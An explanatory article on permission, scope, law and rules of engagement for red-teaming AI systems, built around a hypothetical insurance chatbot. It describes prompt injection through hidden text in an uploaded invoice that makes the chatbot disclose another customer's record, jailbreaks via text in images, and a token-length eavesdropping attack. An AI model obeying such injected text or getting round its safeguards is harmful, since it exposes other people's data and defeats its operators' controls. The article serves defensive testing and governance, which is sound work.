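# Authorisation, scope and responsibility for fixes in red teaming of AI systems

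## What is authorised red teaming of an AI system, and who takes part?

Authorised red teaming of an AI system is the practice of attacking the system with permission, to find its flaws before someone without permission does. Testers may use the same attacks as criminals, such as coaxing a chatbot into producing forbidden text, planting instructions in files it will read, or probing the servers behind it. Testers differ from criminals in having authorisation, which is permission from a party entitled to give it, for named systems, methods and dates. The systems, data, accounts and methods that the permission covers make up the scope of the test, which the parties write down beforehand in a document called the rules of engagement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry on *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a structured effort to find "flaws and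 vulnerabilities", often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to use red teams against classified computer systems, and commercial security firms followed. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). Few AI researchers outside the armed forces and computer security knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON held the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

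### Red teaming, penetration testing and model evaluation

Penetration testing is the established form of authorised attack on computer systems. NIST's entry on *penetration testing* collects several definitions. In one, assessors working under specific constraints try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. Another adds that most such tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one would. Both definitions are about security. An AI red team would report both a way past a company's login page and a company chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to anyone who asks politely. Under these definitions, a penetration tester would report only the first, because the chatbot's advice doesn't involve the failure of a security feature.

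Model evaluation measures a model against a fixed standard, usually a benchmark, which is a set of prompts with a scoring rule that stays the same for every model. This makes scores comparable across models, unlike the results of red teaming. A benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. Red teaming takes far more human effort, as Bullwinkel and colleagues concede, but it can uncover a new kind of harm, or one that arises only where a particular product is in use. Its findings can then be used in the next benchmark.

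In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) treats red teaming as one of several evaluation methods. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) places it within the wider field of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but acknowledges that it lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Some critics doubt that much of the current work should be called red teaming. *What does AI red teaming actually mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports the view that attacking a language model with prompts is closer to stress testing software than to red teaming as security specialists knew it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in questioning assumptions, including whether a problem needs AI at all, and has narrowed to looking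 for defects in finished models.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reviews 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on red teams in cybersecurity. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which security testers settle permission and limits. This suggests that the AI researchers had little practice in asking for permission. It does not show that they lacked permission, since someone who attacks a private copy of a model may not need any. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes the red teaming of generative AI as fragmented and without standard methods.

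### Testing a model and testing a product

By October 2024 Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products, which Bullwinkel and colleagues sort into "models" and "systems". A model typically sits behind an address on a cloud service and returns an answer to each prompt. A system is an application that combines a model with databases, plugins and other software. Testing a model shows what an attacker can get it to produce, while testing a system shows what the attacker can do through it, such as read someone else's files or trigger a payment.

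Results from testing a model do not carry over to a product that uses it, or vice versa. The same model can help a novelist or summarise patient records, where a mistake does far more damage. Japan AI Safety Institute tells organisations that use another company's model to test the whole system, because it may be insecure even when the model is secure and well tested. Sinha and colleagues explain that components that are safe individually can interact to make an unsafe whole, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if the right controls surround them. A product can therefore be safe to use even if its model has a known weakness, which makes it harder to claim that the model provider alone is responsible for dealing with that weakness.

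A test result applies only to the system under test, which is the exact combination of model version, instructions, filters, data sources, tools and permissions that the tester attacked. If the instructions change, the result may no longer hold. Even when nothing changes, the same input can produce different outputs, so an attack that fails during the test may work a week later on a real customer. Testers who follow the Japanese guide therefore decide in advance what counts as success and how many times to try.

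### The three layers

In a hypothetical example, an insurer offers its customers a chatbot, which a software company built for it around a large language model. An AI company trained the model, and a cloud company hosts it. Customers can upload documents, such as a repair invoice, and the chatbot can query the insurer's customer records to answer questions about a claim. The chatbot's components fall into three layers.

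| Layer | Components | In the insurer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the behaviour learned in training | The language model, including its tendency to refuse certain requests |
| Application | Instructions, retrieval, tools, access rights, filters and the handling of outputs | The standing instruction to act as an insurance assistant, the code that adds an uploaded invoice to the prompt, the query function for customer records |
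| Network | Transport, hosting, model-serving software and identity services | The encrypted connections, the cloud servers, the software that runs the model, the service that checks logins |

The network layer is easy to overlook because it isn't specific to AI, but it can leak a conversation even when the model works correctly. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack by Weiss and others on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, in which an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted answers from the lengths of their tokens, the word fragments that a model generates. The fix was to send the data more safely, since retraining the model would not have helped.

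Other schemes divide the system differently. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has application, platform and model layers, with two more above them for business use and information. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a security non-profit, has four areas of testing: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and behaviour at runtime. Three layers are enough to find the technical source of a flaw, since CoSAI's extra two mainly concern who governs the data and the use of the system.

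Filters are the component most likely to cause confusion about where a flaw lies. A filter inspects text entering or leaving the model and blocks what it detects as forbidden. Japan AI Safety Institute describes filters in front of the model, filters behind it, and additional language models that screen for attacks. The technique does not determine who runs them. According to CoSAI, the provider of a managed AI platform supplies basic guardrails (CoSAI's word for such protections) and the customer builds the application's safety systems; a customer that rents only computing power must also supply the guardrails around the model. CoSAI's framework makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and moderation, and also lists output filtering among the application developer's tasks.

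When the insurer's chatbot declines a request, the refusal may come from the model's training, from a filter run by the model provider or platform provider, or from the software company's own code. The customer sees the same message in every case. If the chatbot answers a request it should have declined, any of these protections may have failed, or a protection that everyone assumed was in place may never have existed.

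### The parties

Each company in the example has one role. The AI company is the model provider, which trains and supplies the model. The cloud company is the platform provider, which hosts the model and supplies the computing services on which the application runs. The software company is the application developer. The insurer is the deploying organisation, which puts the product to use and decides which data it handles and which users it serves. CoSAI uses a finer division of eight roles. One is "model serving", which means running the software that loads a model and answers requests. CoSAI separates this from training the model and from supplying the machines.

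Companies often hold several roles at once. CoSAI's framework lists Google among both the providers of foundation models and the cloud platforms. With a fully managed product such as ChatGPT, a single provider runs everything from the infrastructure to the application. Customers can also take on some of these roles. Japan AI Safety Institute lists five ways for an organisation to use a language model, ranging from training its own to calling someone else's over the internet. Between these extremes, an organisation can run an openly released model itself, sometimes after fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. An insurer that fine-tuned such a model would have contributed to the model layer, and the original provider could no longer fix the insurer's copy. A company's role therefore has to be determined from the components it controls rather than from its name or line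 of business.

The tester may be the organisation's own red team or an outside firm. Under the Japanese guide, whoever plans and conducts the attacks should be independent of the manager responsible for developing the system, and that manager handles the repairs. Microsoft also separates these jobs within the company. Its red team identifies risks, and its product teams have the resources to reduce them.

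Red teaming can also affect third parties whose systems connect to the product. For example, if the insurer's chatbot can book appointments through a repair garage's online calendar, an attack on the chatbot could reach that calendar. The garage had no part in building the chatbot and may not know that anyone is testing it.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and flaws

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. It works because the application joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and the text of any document it retrieves into one string for the model. An attacker can type the injected text directly or leave it in a web page or file for the application to pick up. Specialists call the second method indirect prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* points out that the text can be imperceptible to humans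 as long as the model processes it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden command to approve it for interview.

Developers have tried to mark data as separate from instructions, or to train models to prioritise instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers these methods useful but incomplete because they work on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two" (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*). It suggests treating the model as a confusable deputy. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider manipulates into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The insurer's chatbot fits this description because it can query customer records and the person chatting with it cannot.

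A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its provider trained it to refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the request appeared as text in an image. They attribute this to insufficient safety training, so the weakness is in the model layer.

Security writers disagree on how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, from a research group at KU Leuven, describes a jailbreak as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method of reaching it. OWASP's entry, in its Japanese version *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to the entry, developers can reduce injection through safeguards in their instructions and input handling, whereas preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the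 model's training and safety mechanisms. This distinction is a helpful but rough guide to who must act, because better defences against injected documents probably need work on the model as well as on the application, as Bullwinkel and colleagues argue.

Both kinds of attack exploit flaws. A flaw is any condition or behaviour that lets someone or something violate one of the system's policies, whether on safety, security or another matter. A security vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to gain access, data or control. Microsoft's team found one in a video-processing service, where an outdated component could let a malicious file reach internal systems. The team also tested an image generator for gender bias by sending it prompts that didn't state anyone's gender, 50 times each, and labelling the people in the pictures by hand. A generator that draws every secretary as a woman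 has a flaw if the company's policy rules out stereotyping, even though nobody has broken into anything.

The insurer hires an outside firm to test the chatbot. A tester, logged in as an ordinary customer, uploads a repair invoice containing hidden text. The chatbot reads the invoice and replies with another customer's record. CoSAI uses a similar case to divide duties among the parties, but the first question is whether the test was permitted. The insurer agreed to it but owns neither the model nor the cloud platform, and nobody asked the customer whose record was disclosed. The second question is where the flaw is. It could be in the model that acted on the invoice's text, the application that let the chatbot read every customer's record, or the identity service that did not check which user the chatbot was acting for. The third question is who should fix it, since the insurer, the software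 company, the cloud company and the AI company can each point to a component that belongs to one of the others.

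## Who can authorise a test, and how far does the permission reach?

Permission to test a computer system has to come from someone entitled to control access to it. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access is unauthorised if they neither have the right to control that kind of access nor have consent from someone who does. The insurer in the example has that right over only some parts of its chatbot, so its contract with the testing firm covers only some of the systems the tester will access.

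The insurer decides who may use the chatbot and which customer records the chatbot can query, and it can permit attacks on both. It can also permit attacks on the chatbot's code if the software company has handed the code over. If the software company instead runs the chatbot in its own cloud account and sells it to the insurer as a service, the insurer also needs the software company's agreement.

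The model belongs to neither of them. Everything the tester types into the chatbot goes to the AI company's model, probably through the software company's account. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for business customers makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including that of people who come in through the customer's own application. The customer must not let those people "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Under terms like these, a jailbreak carried out without asking the AI company would put the software company in breach. OpenAI could suspend the software company's access, without warning if it judged that necessary, and the chatbot would stop working for every policyholder. The agreement also protects each side from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer that breaks the restriction on bypassing safeguards loses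 that protection. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer version in force since 1 January 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals and took effect the same day, contain the same words about protective measures.

The repair garage's calendar belongs to the garage. The insurer may book appointments in it, but that doesn't entitle the insurer to attack it or let somebody else do so. OpenAI (2026) applied the same principle in its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, which pays outsiders for reporting ways to abuse its products. Tests in the scheme that involve the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside software, must comply with the terms of service of any third party. The insurer's simplest solution is to connect the chatbot to a copy of the calendar during the test. A copy is especially useful if the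 system under test can act by itself, because an AI agent can reach somebody else's system without the tester sending it there.

The insurer can authorise a tester to try to extract its customer records, but it can't waive the rights that privacy law gives those customers, including the one whose record the chatbot disclosed. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, points out that some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable data breach, and suggests that a written authorisation may help to distinguish a test from a breach. Using invented policyholders is safer, because the chatbot then discloses no real person's record if the hidden text in the invoice works.

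| Component | Who can permit an attack on it | Form of permission |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's instructions, code and filters | The insurer, together with the software company if that company runs the chatbot | Signed contract and rules of engagement |
| Customer records and accounts | The insurer, within privacy law | Written authorisation, preferably for invented customers only |
| The model and the AI company's safeguards | The AI company | Written approval that names the tester, or a public programme that covers the test |
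| Rented servers and storage | The cloud company, for the account holder's own resources | Published testing policy, with separate approval for anything it excludes |
| The garage's calendar | The garage | The garage's written consent, or a copy used in its place |

### What model providers allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid unauthorised attempts to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version that ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, prohibits bypassing its products' guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. The policy applies to businesses that use the company's Claude models through a cloud provider, and to the end users of products built on Claude. If the insurer's chatbot ran on Claude, the policy would cover the tester even if they had never opened an Anthropic account. OpenAI's *Usage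 policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, list "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" among the forbidden uses.

OpenAI's wording is broader, because people can test a model's safety without circumventing anything. An outsider who repeated Microsoft's gender-bias test of an image generator without permission would probably not breach Anthropic's clause, because ordinary prompts don't bypass any guardrail. But the test could count as unsolicited safety testing under OpenAI's policies. The same policies allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" in a passage about training rival models, but they don't define the line between evaluation and safety testing.

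Anthropic's rules against using Claude to break into computers make an exception for security research and testing carried out "with the authorization of the system owner". For example, a tester with an insurer's authorisation may use Claude to look for holes in the insurer's servers. A separate rule bans bypassing Claude's own guardrails without Anthropic's permission, so the insurer's authorisation is not enough for that.

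The invoice test falls between the two. Its hidden text is a prompt injection, which Anthropic mentions by name, but the test targets the insurer's rule about who may see which record. Anthropic's clause concerns guardrails "established within our products", so a testing firm could argue that an attack on the insurer's access rules doesn't breach it. The firm would be wiser to ask Anthropic than to rely on that argument.

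OpenAI may make exceptions to its policies for specific partners, but these "apply only to the approved partner, use, and conditions". An exception granted to the software company would therefore not automatically cover an outside testing firm, and the request should name the firm. OpenAI also refers people reporting security vulnerabilities to a disclosure policy that explains how to "Request authorization for testing". Anthropic invites security professionals to apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts the filters that would otherwise block their work. The program helps people use Claude to test other systems, but it doesn't clearly permit them to attack Claude itself.

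A company can use a bug bounty to give everyone permission at once. In an undated version of its rules on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI told participants: "You are authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy." These rules overrode any other agreement that conflicted with them, which could matter to a researcher whose test the general usage policies forbid. Participants could test only the listed systems and use only their own accounts. If they came across anyone else's data, they had to stop, report it at once and delete their copies. OpenAI paid no reward for jailbreaks, but it promised legal protection for research into them if the researcher followed the rules.

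A bounty covers only the systems its sponsor lists, so none of this permission extends to the insurer's chatbot. A tester could have OpenAI's permission to attack ChatGPT but no one's permission to attack an insurance assistant built on the same model.

### What cloud platforms allow

Cloud companies have been dealing with penetration testers for much longer, and their policies are more permissive. By 2025 both Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure let customers run penetration tests on resources in their own accounts without asking first, though Amazon limited this to a list of services. Both companies excluded ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops responding, and Microsoft also forbade testers to touch other customers' systems or data. These exclusions exist because many cloud customers share the same machines, and one customer can't accept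 the risk of a crash on behalf of the others.

Such a policy gives permission to the holder of the cloud account. If that is the software company, the insurer can't invoke the policy on its own. The permission covers servers, storage and networks, but a model offered through the same cloud comes with its provider's terms. A company that uses Claude through a cloud platform must still follow Anthropic's usage policy, so the cloud company's consent to testing its servers doesn't extend to jailbreaking the model that runs on them.

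### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Breaking a company's terms is a breach of contract, and the company usually responds by closing the account. Unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and it also lets companies sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI developers could use the Act against researchers who use their models in unintended ways.

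A jailbreak typed into an ordinary account is probably not unauthorised access. The provider gave the user an account and invited them to send text, and the user never enters a part of the computer that the provider had closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for money, although his department forbade private use of it. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to look up the information, whatever his reason. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot is in much the same position, because they are entitled to use the model even though the provider forbids this particular use.

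The comparison has limits. The Court left open whether a restriction that exists only in a contract or policy can ever count, and a provider might argue that a safety filter is a technical barrier like a password. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the statute to attacks on AI models is complicated. They also report that when OpenAI sought to dismiss a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*, it alleged that the newspaper's research, which involved prompting its model, amounted to hacking.

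Opening a second account after the provider has closed the first would also weaken a tester's position, because the provider had already withdrawn their permission to use the service. A tester who reads another policyholder's record without the insurer's consent has obtained data that was never open to them, which is much closer to what the statute was written to prevent. Having asked for the record in plain English would be a poor defence.

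In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Act. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results primarily to promote security or safety. The policy guides federal prosecutors and doesn't prevent a company from suing. Its definition may not cover all AI research, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may have no security flaw. Longpre and colleagues had to extend the definition to cover any behaviour that a provider's usage policy disallows.

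The British Act makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. As passed, the Act contains no defence for good-faith research, but in December 2025 the UK's security minister said that the government was looking at adding one. The US Supreme Court's reasoning doesn't bind British courts, and the Act's definition of unauthorised access refers to consent for the "kind" of access in question. A provider could therefore argue that it consented to ordinary conversation but not to jailbreaking. That argument seems weak against a tester who only obtains rude text, but the possibility of it makes written consent more valuable in the UK.

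Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Security researchers already had one, and a petition asked for another to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the Office's recommendation. The Office reasoned largely that the researchers' difficulties came from terms of service and account suspensions, which an exemption from Section 1201 would not remove. The refusal left AI researchers without express protection, but the reasoning helps them a little because it suggests that much of their work may not involve circumvention.

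As Longpre and colleagues point out, a company's promise not to sue gives no protection from criminal law. In some places, knowingly generating certain images is a crime, even for a red team checking whether a model will produce them. Only a government can permit such testing, by statute or through a prosecution policy like the Justice Department's.

### Researchers without a contract

A testing firm can negotiate for the permissions it needs, but many people who find flaws in AI systems are academics, journalists or hobbyists with an ordinary account and nobody to negotiate with. They are unlikely to be sued, but they could well lose their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. In the one case they describe in detail, an artist was investigating whether Midjourney's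 image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again.

This evidence is thin because it comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, with most details withheld to keep people anonymous. The researchers recognise that their sample leaves out anyone the risk deterred altogether, so it can't show how much research never took place. Their review of seven companies' policies is easier to check. They found an appeals process for suspended accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies offered a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and keep to stated rules. Most of these promises covered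 traditional security problems, such as account break-ins, but not jailbreaks or harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Researchers can avoid the problem by downloading an openly released model and attacking it on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason Meta's Llama models are popular in such research. The researchers don't need an account, so there is nothing for a provider to suspend. But results from a private copy of Llama don't carry over to ChatGPT or to the insurer's chatbot.

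### The 2024 proposal for safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary promises. Under one, the legal safe harbour, a company would not threaten or sue anyone who did good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the copyright statute, and waive any conflicting terms of its own. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research had been in good faith, but it couldn't waive the other party's rights. GitHub, which hosts software code, handles this limit in its bug bounty by sharing a researcher's findings with an affected third party only after that party agrees not to take legal action.

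The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who followed the rules, would reinstate those it had suspended by mistake, and would run a transparent appeals process. It would also offer a research access programme with independent review, and would not restrict research merely because the findings might embarrass it.

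In return, researchers would accept duties much like those in existing bug bounties. They would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt services or deliberately look at other people's data. If a flaw exposed such data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. The protection would cover the study of any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. A company could no longer be the sole judge of good faith, which Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of the legal promise.

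Companies have reason to hesitate, because a person who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher and use a promise not to ban researchers as an excuse. Supporters of a safe harbour reply that the protection depends on people's conduct, not on what they call themselves. Someone who never reports a flaw, or who publishes a dangerous method straight away, breaks the rules and loses the protection. Whatever was illegal before remains illegal, and anyone who invokes the safe harbour must be able to justify their actions in court.

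This answers the objection well for the legal promise but less well for the technical one. A lawsuit comes after the event, when a court can see whether the person reported what they found. A provider that receives repeated requests about explosives has to decide at once whether to cut the user off, and a researcher's requests look the same as a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty. They suggest that universities or non-profit bodies vet researchers in advance, issue them with traceable access keys, and answer for any misuse of those keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Where a company won't share control over access, an appeals process would at least correct mistakes afterwards. Vetting protects better against misuse, but it brings back some of the exclusivity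 the proposal was meant to end, because a hobbyist without an institution would again need someone to vouch for them.

### What companies had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained ambiguous. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued to policymakers that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing comparable for research on AI safety. Eight months later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that still no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. This finding comes from people who were campaigning for the change,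 but the companies' own terms support it.

Many safe harbours still covered only security. The policy IBM (2025) published in February closely follows the Justice Department's definition and protects testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability". Research showing that an IBM chatbot gave worse answers to women would be hard to fit within that description.

HackerOne (2026) tried to fill this gap on 20 January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text for organisations that want to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. HackerOne offers it alongside its older text for security research. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the new text builds on the older one and on the Justice Department's policy. It extends to AI safety and unintended behaviour, which the older text did not clearly cover. A shared text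 saves companies from drafting their own and lets researchers learn one set of rules. It protects researchers only against companies that have adopted it.

The companies have changed less in how they treat researchers' accounts. OpenAI lets users appeal against a suspension, as it already did in 2024. Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences resemble the vetting that Longpre and colleagues wanted, except that Anthropic does the vetting itself. Both companies' general terms still require permission before a test, so an unvetted researcher who jailbreaks a model outside a public programme risks losing their account.

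A provider that adopted the whole proposal could still protect researchers only in its own part of the chain. Suppose one of the insurer's policyholders, whom nobody has hired to test the chatbot, uploads an invoice with hidden text out of curiosity and receives a stranger's record. The AI company may have promised not to sue or ban her, but the insurer decides whether she had any right to try it on the chatbot. If the insurer has published no policy, she can only find out by reporting what she did.

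## What do the rules of engagement for an AI test contain?

The insurer and the testing firm it hires sign rules of engagement before the test begins, so the firm, unlike the curious policyholder, should know in detail what the insurer will tolerate. These rules turn the permissions that the insurer has gathered from the other companies into limits that a tester can check before typing anything.

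### The NIST template

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Special Publication 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) contains a rules of engagement template that covers most of what any test needs. The guide is meant for US federal agencies, but other organisations may use it and arrange the clauses as they like.

| Clause | What it fixes |
|---|---|
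| Purpose | Who is testing whom, and why |
| Scope | The limits of the test, in terms of actions and expected outcomes |
| Assumptions and risks | What both sides take for granted, what harm the test could do, and how the testers will reduce it |
| Personnel | The names of the testers, and contacts in management and incident response |
| Schedule, site and equipment | Dates, hours and milestones, where the testers may work from, and which tools they may use |
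| Incident handling | What halts the test, whom to call, and how testing resumes |
| Target systems | The systems that testers may attack, and an "exclude list" of those they may not |
| Permitted activity | Allowed and forbidden methods, including whether testers may create or change files and what they must do with those files afterwards |
| Data handling | How the testers gather, store, send and destroy data |
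| Reporting | What each report contains and how often the client receives one |
| Signatures | Confirmation from the lead tester and the client's senior management that they understand the scope and limits |

A real criminal may attack during the test, so the rules include a way to tell the testers' machines from everyone else's. The test data is sensitive because a list of a company's vulnerabilities would help an attacker. Some organisations cut off an outside firm's access to the data once the firm has delivered its final report. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the client's staff then check that the data has been properly erased.

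Nearly all of this applies to the insurer's chatbot. The main gap is that the template identifies a target by network address, operating system and application. The software company can rewrite the chatbot's instructions overnight, and the AI company can replace the model, without changing the address. By the second week, a tester could be attacking a different system from the one in the signed rules.

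### Recording the configuration

The rules for an AI test therefore need to describe the whole system under test. The planning guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) lists many things to find out beforehand, including the model and how the organisation obtains it, the system instructions, the filters before and after the model, the plug-ins and their privileges, and the settings and rate limits of the connection to the model. The settings usually include a "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary.

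OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live service. It also advises testers to send attacks through the application, so that they pass through the same filters as a customer's messages. A tester who sends prompts straight to the model may report an attack that the insurer's filter would have stopped. If someone changes the configuration during the test, the testers should record the results from before and after the change separately.

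A separate clause should state whether each attempt begins with an empty memory, because some chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations, and text that a tester plants in one attempt may affect a later one. Some systems also learn from what their users type. AISI warns that hostile input can degrade such a system and advises the parties to discuss beforehand how far they could restore it.

### Access, and the choice between production and a copy

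In black-box testing, the tester knows nothing about the inside of the system, which is closer to the position of an outside attacker. In white-box testing, the tester has the system's design and sometimes its code, and can use them to aim at particular defences. The rules can set a different level of access for each component. AISI points out that black-box testing is basically the only option for a commercial model itself, but the insurer could still give the tester the chatbot's instructions and code.

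Testers can easily forget to arrange access to logs. Commercial providers may release only limited logs, and a tester who discovers this after a successful attack may be unable to work out what happened. AISI advises red teams to ask providers for logs while preparing the test.

Testing in production gives the most realistic results but can slow the service for real customers or expose their data. Testing a copy of the system avoids these risks, though AISI cautions that the results may differ from those in production. The insurer's best choice is probably a copy with the same configuration as the live chatbot and a database of invented policyholders. The test would still be somewhat less realistic, because invented records tend to be tidier than real ones.

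### Attempts and rate limits

Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the rules should specify how many times the tester repeats each attack. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of working at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot is safe from someone who can upload invoices all day. If the chatbot's memory lets one attempt affect the next, the attempts aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply.

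The number of attempts needed depends on the harm. Ten may be enough to test whether the system makes an off-topic joke, but the insurer would want hundreds to test whether it reveals another customer's medical claim. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a high-impact result because it is rare, and recommends reporting how often an attack succeeded instead of a single pass or fail.

Providers may limit how often testers can repeat an attack. Fifty attacks with 300 attempts each make 15,000 requests, which may exceed the AI company's limits and will add to the software company's bill. If a provider's licence restricts the number of queries, AISI recommends avoiding attacks that flood the service and single queries that use a lot of computing power. The rules should therefore set a maximum request rate as well as a minimum number of attempts.

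### Scoring and the decision that follows

The rules should define what counts as a successful attack before anyone has seen a result, because the parties may judge the same reply differently and both have an interest in the answer. If the chatbot reveals another customer's surname but not their address, the testing firm may call it a leak, while the software company may call it a harmless slip. In an ordinary penetration test, it is usually clear whether the tester got in.

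OWASP AI Exchange proposes that a system fails the test if the harm is too severe given how likely the attack is. If the attack succeeds but sets off an alert, the speed of the response counts too, and the organisation may decide to accept the risk. For harmful content, severity also depends on how easily a user could find the same material elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues report the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores whether a web search would have produced the same text.

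The rules should name the people who score replies that a program would judge poorly, and who settle disagreements over the scores. A program can check whether a reply contains a policy number, but it is much worse at judging whether medical advice is dangerous.

If an attack worked twice in 300 attempts, somebody at the insurer still has to decide whether to launch the chatbot, delay it or remove its access to customer records. The NIST template has the lead tester and senior managers sign for their responsibilities during the test. AISI makes the manager in charge of developing the system responsible for planning improvements. The rules for an AI test should also name the person who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That person should be senior enough to delay a launch, and preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

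### Harmful outputs, personal data and testers' welfare

A transcript of a successful jailbreak is evidence of a flaw, but it may also contain instructions for a crime and a working method for obtaining more. The NIST template's clause on data handling covers lists of vulnerabilities, and the parties can extend it to these transcripts. They might encrypt the transcripts, restrict who can read them, and put only a short excerpt in the report. If a test discloses personal data, the safest rule is to keep the minimum that proves the disclosure and delete the rest.

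Testing may also harm the testers. Sinha and colleagues compare this risk to the one content moderators face from viewing violent or abusive material all day. They recommend limiting testers' exposure and providing recovery services when a test covers psychological harms. The insurer's testers will mostly read invoices, so a right to decline a task and someone to talk to may be enough. A firm testing an image generator for violent content would need much more, such as shorter shifts and software that blurs pictures until a tester chooses to view them.

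### What stops a test

Scarfone and colleagues want the rules to contain criteria for halting, a plan for what the testers do if they damage the network or a real attacker appears, and a process for letting them back in. AISI similarly advises the parties to agree on "stop/go criteria" and an estimate of the possible damage. Neither guide supplies a full list of criteria, which would depend on the system. For the insurer's chatbot, the test should stop if:

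- a real customer's data appears
- the chatbot reaches a system outside the scope
- the live service slows down or fails
- the model produces material that is illegal to possess
- a company withdraws its permission or suspends an account
- someone notices signs of a real attack

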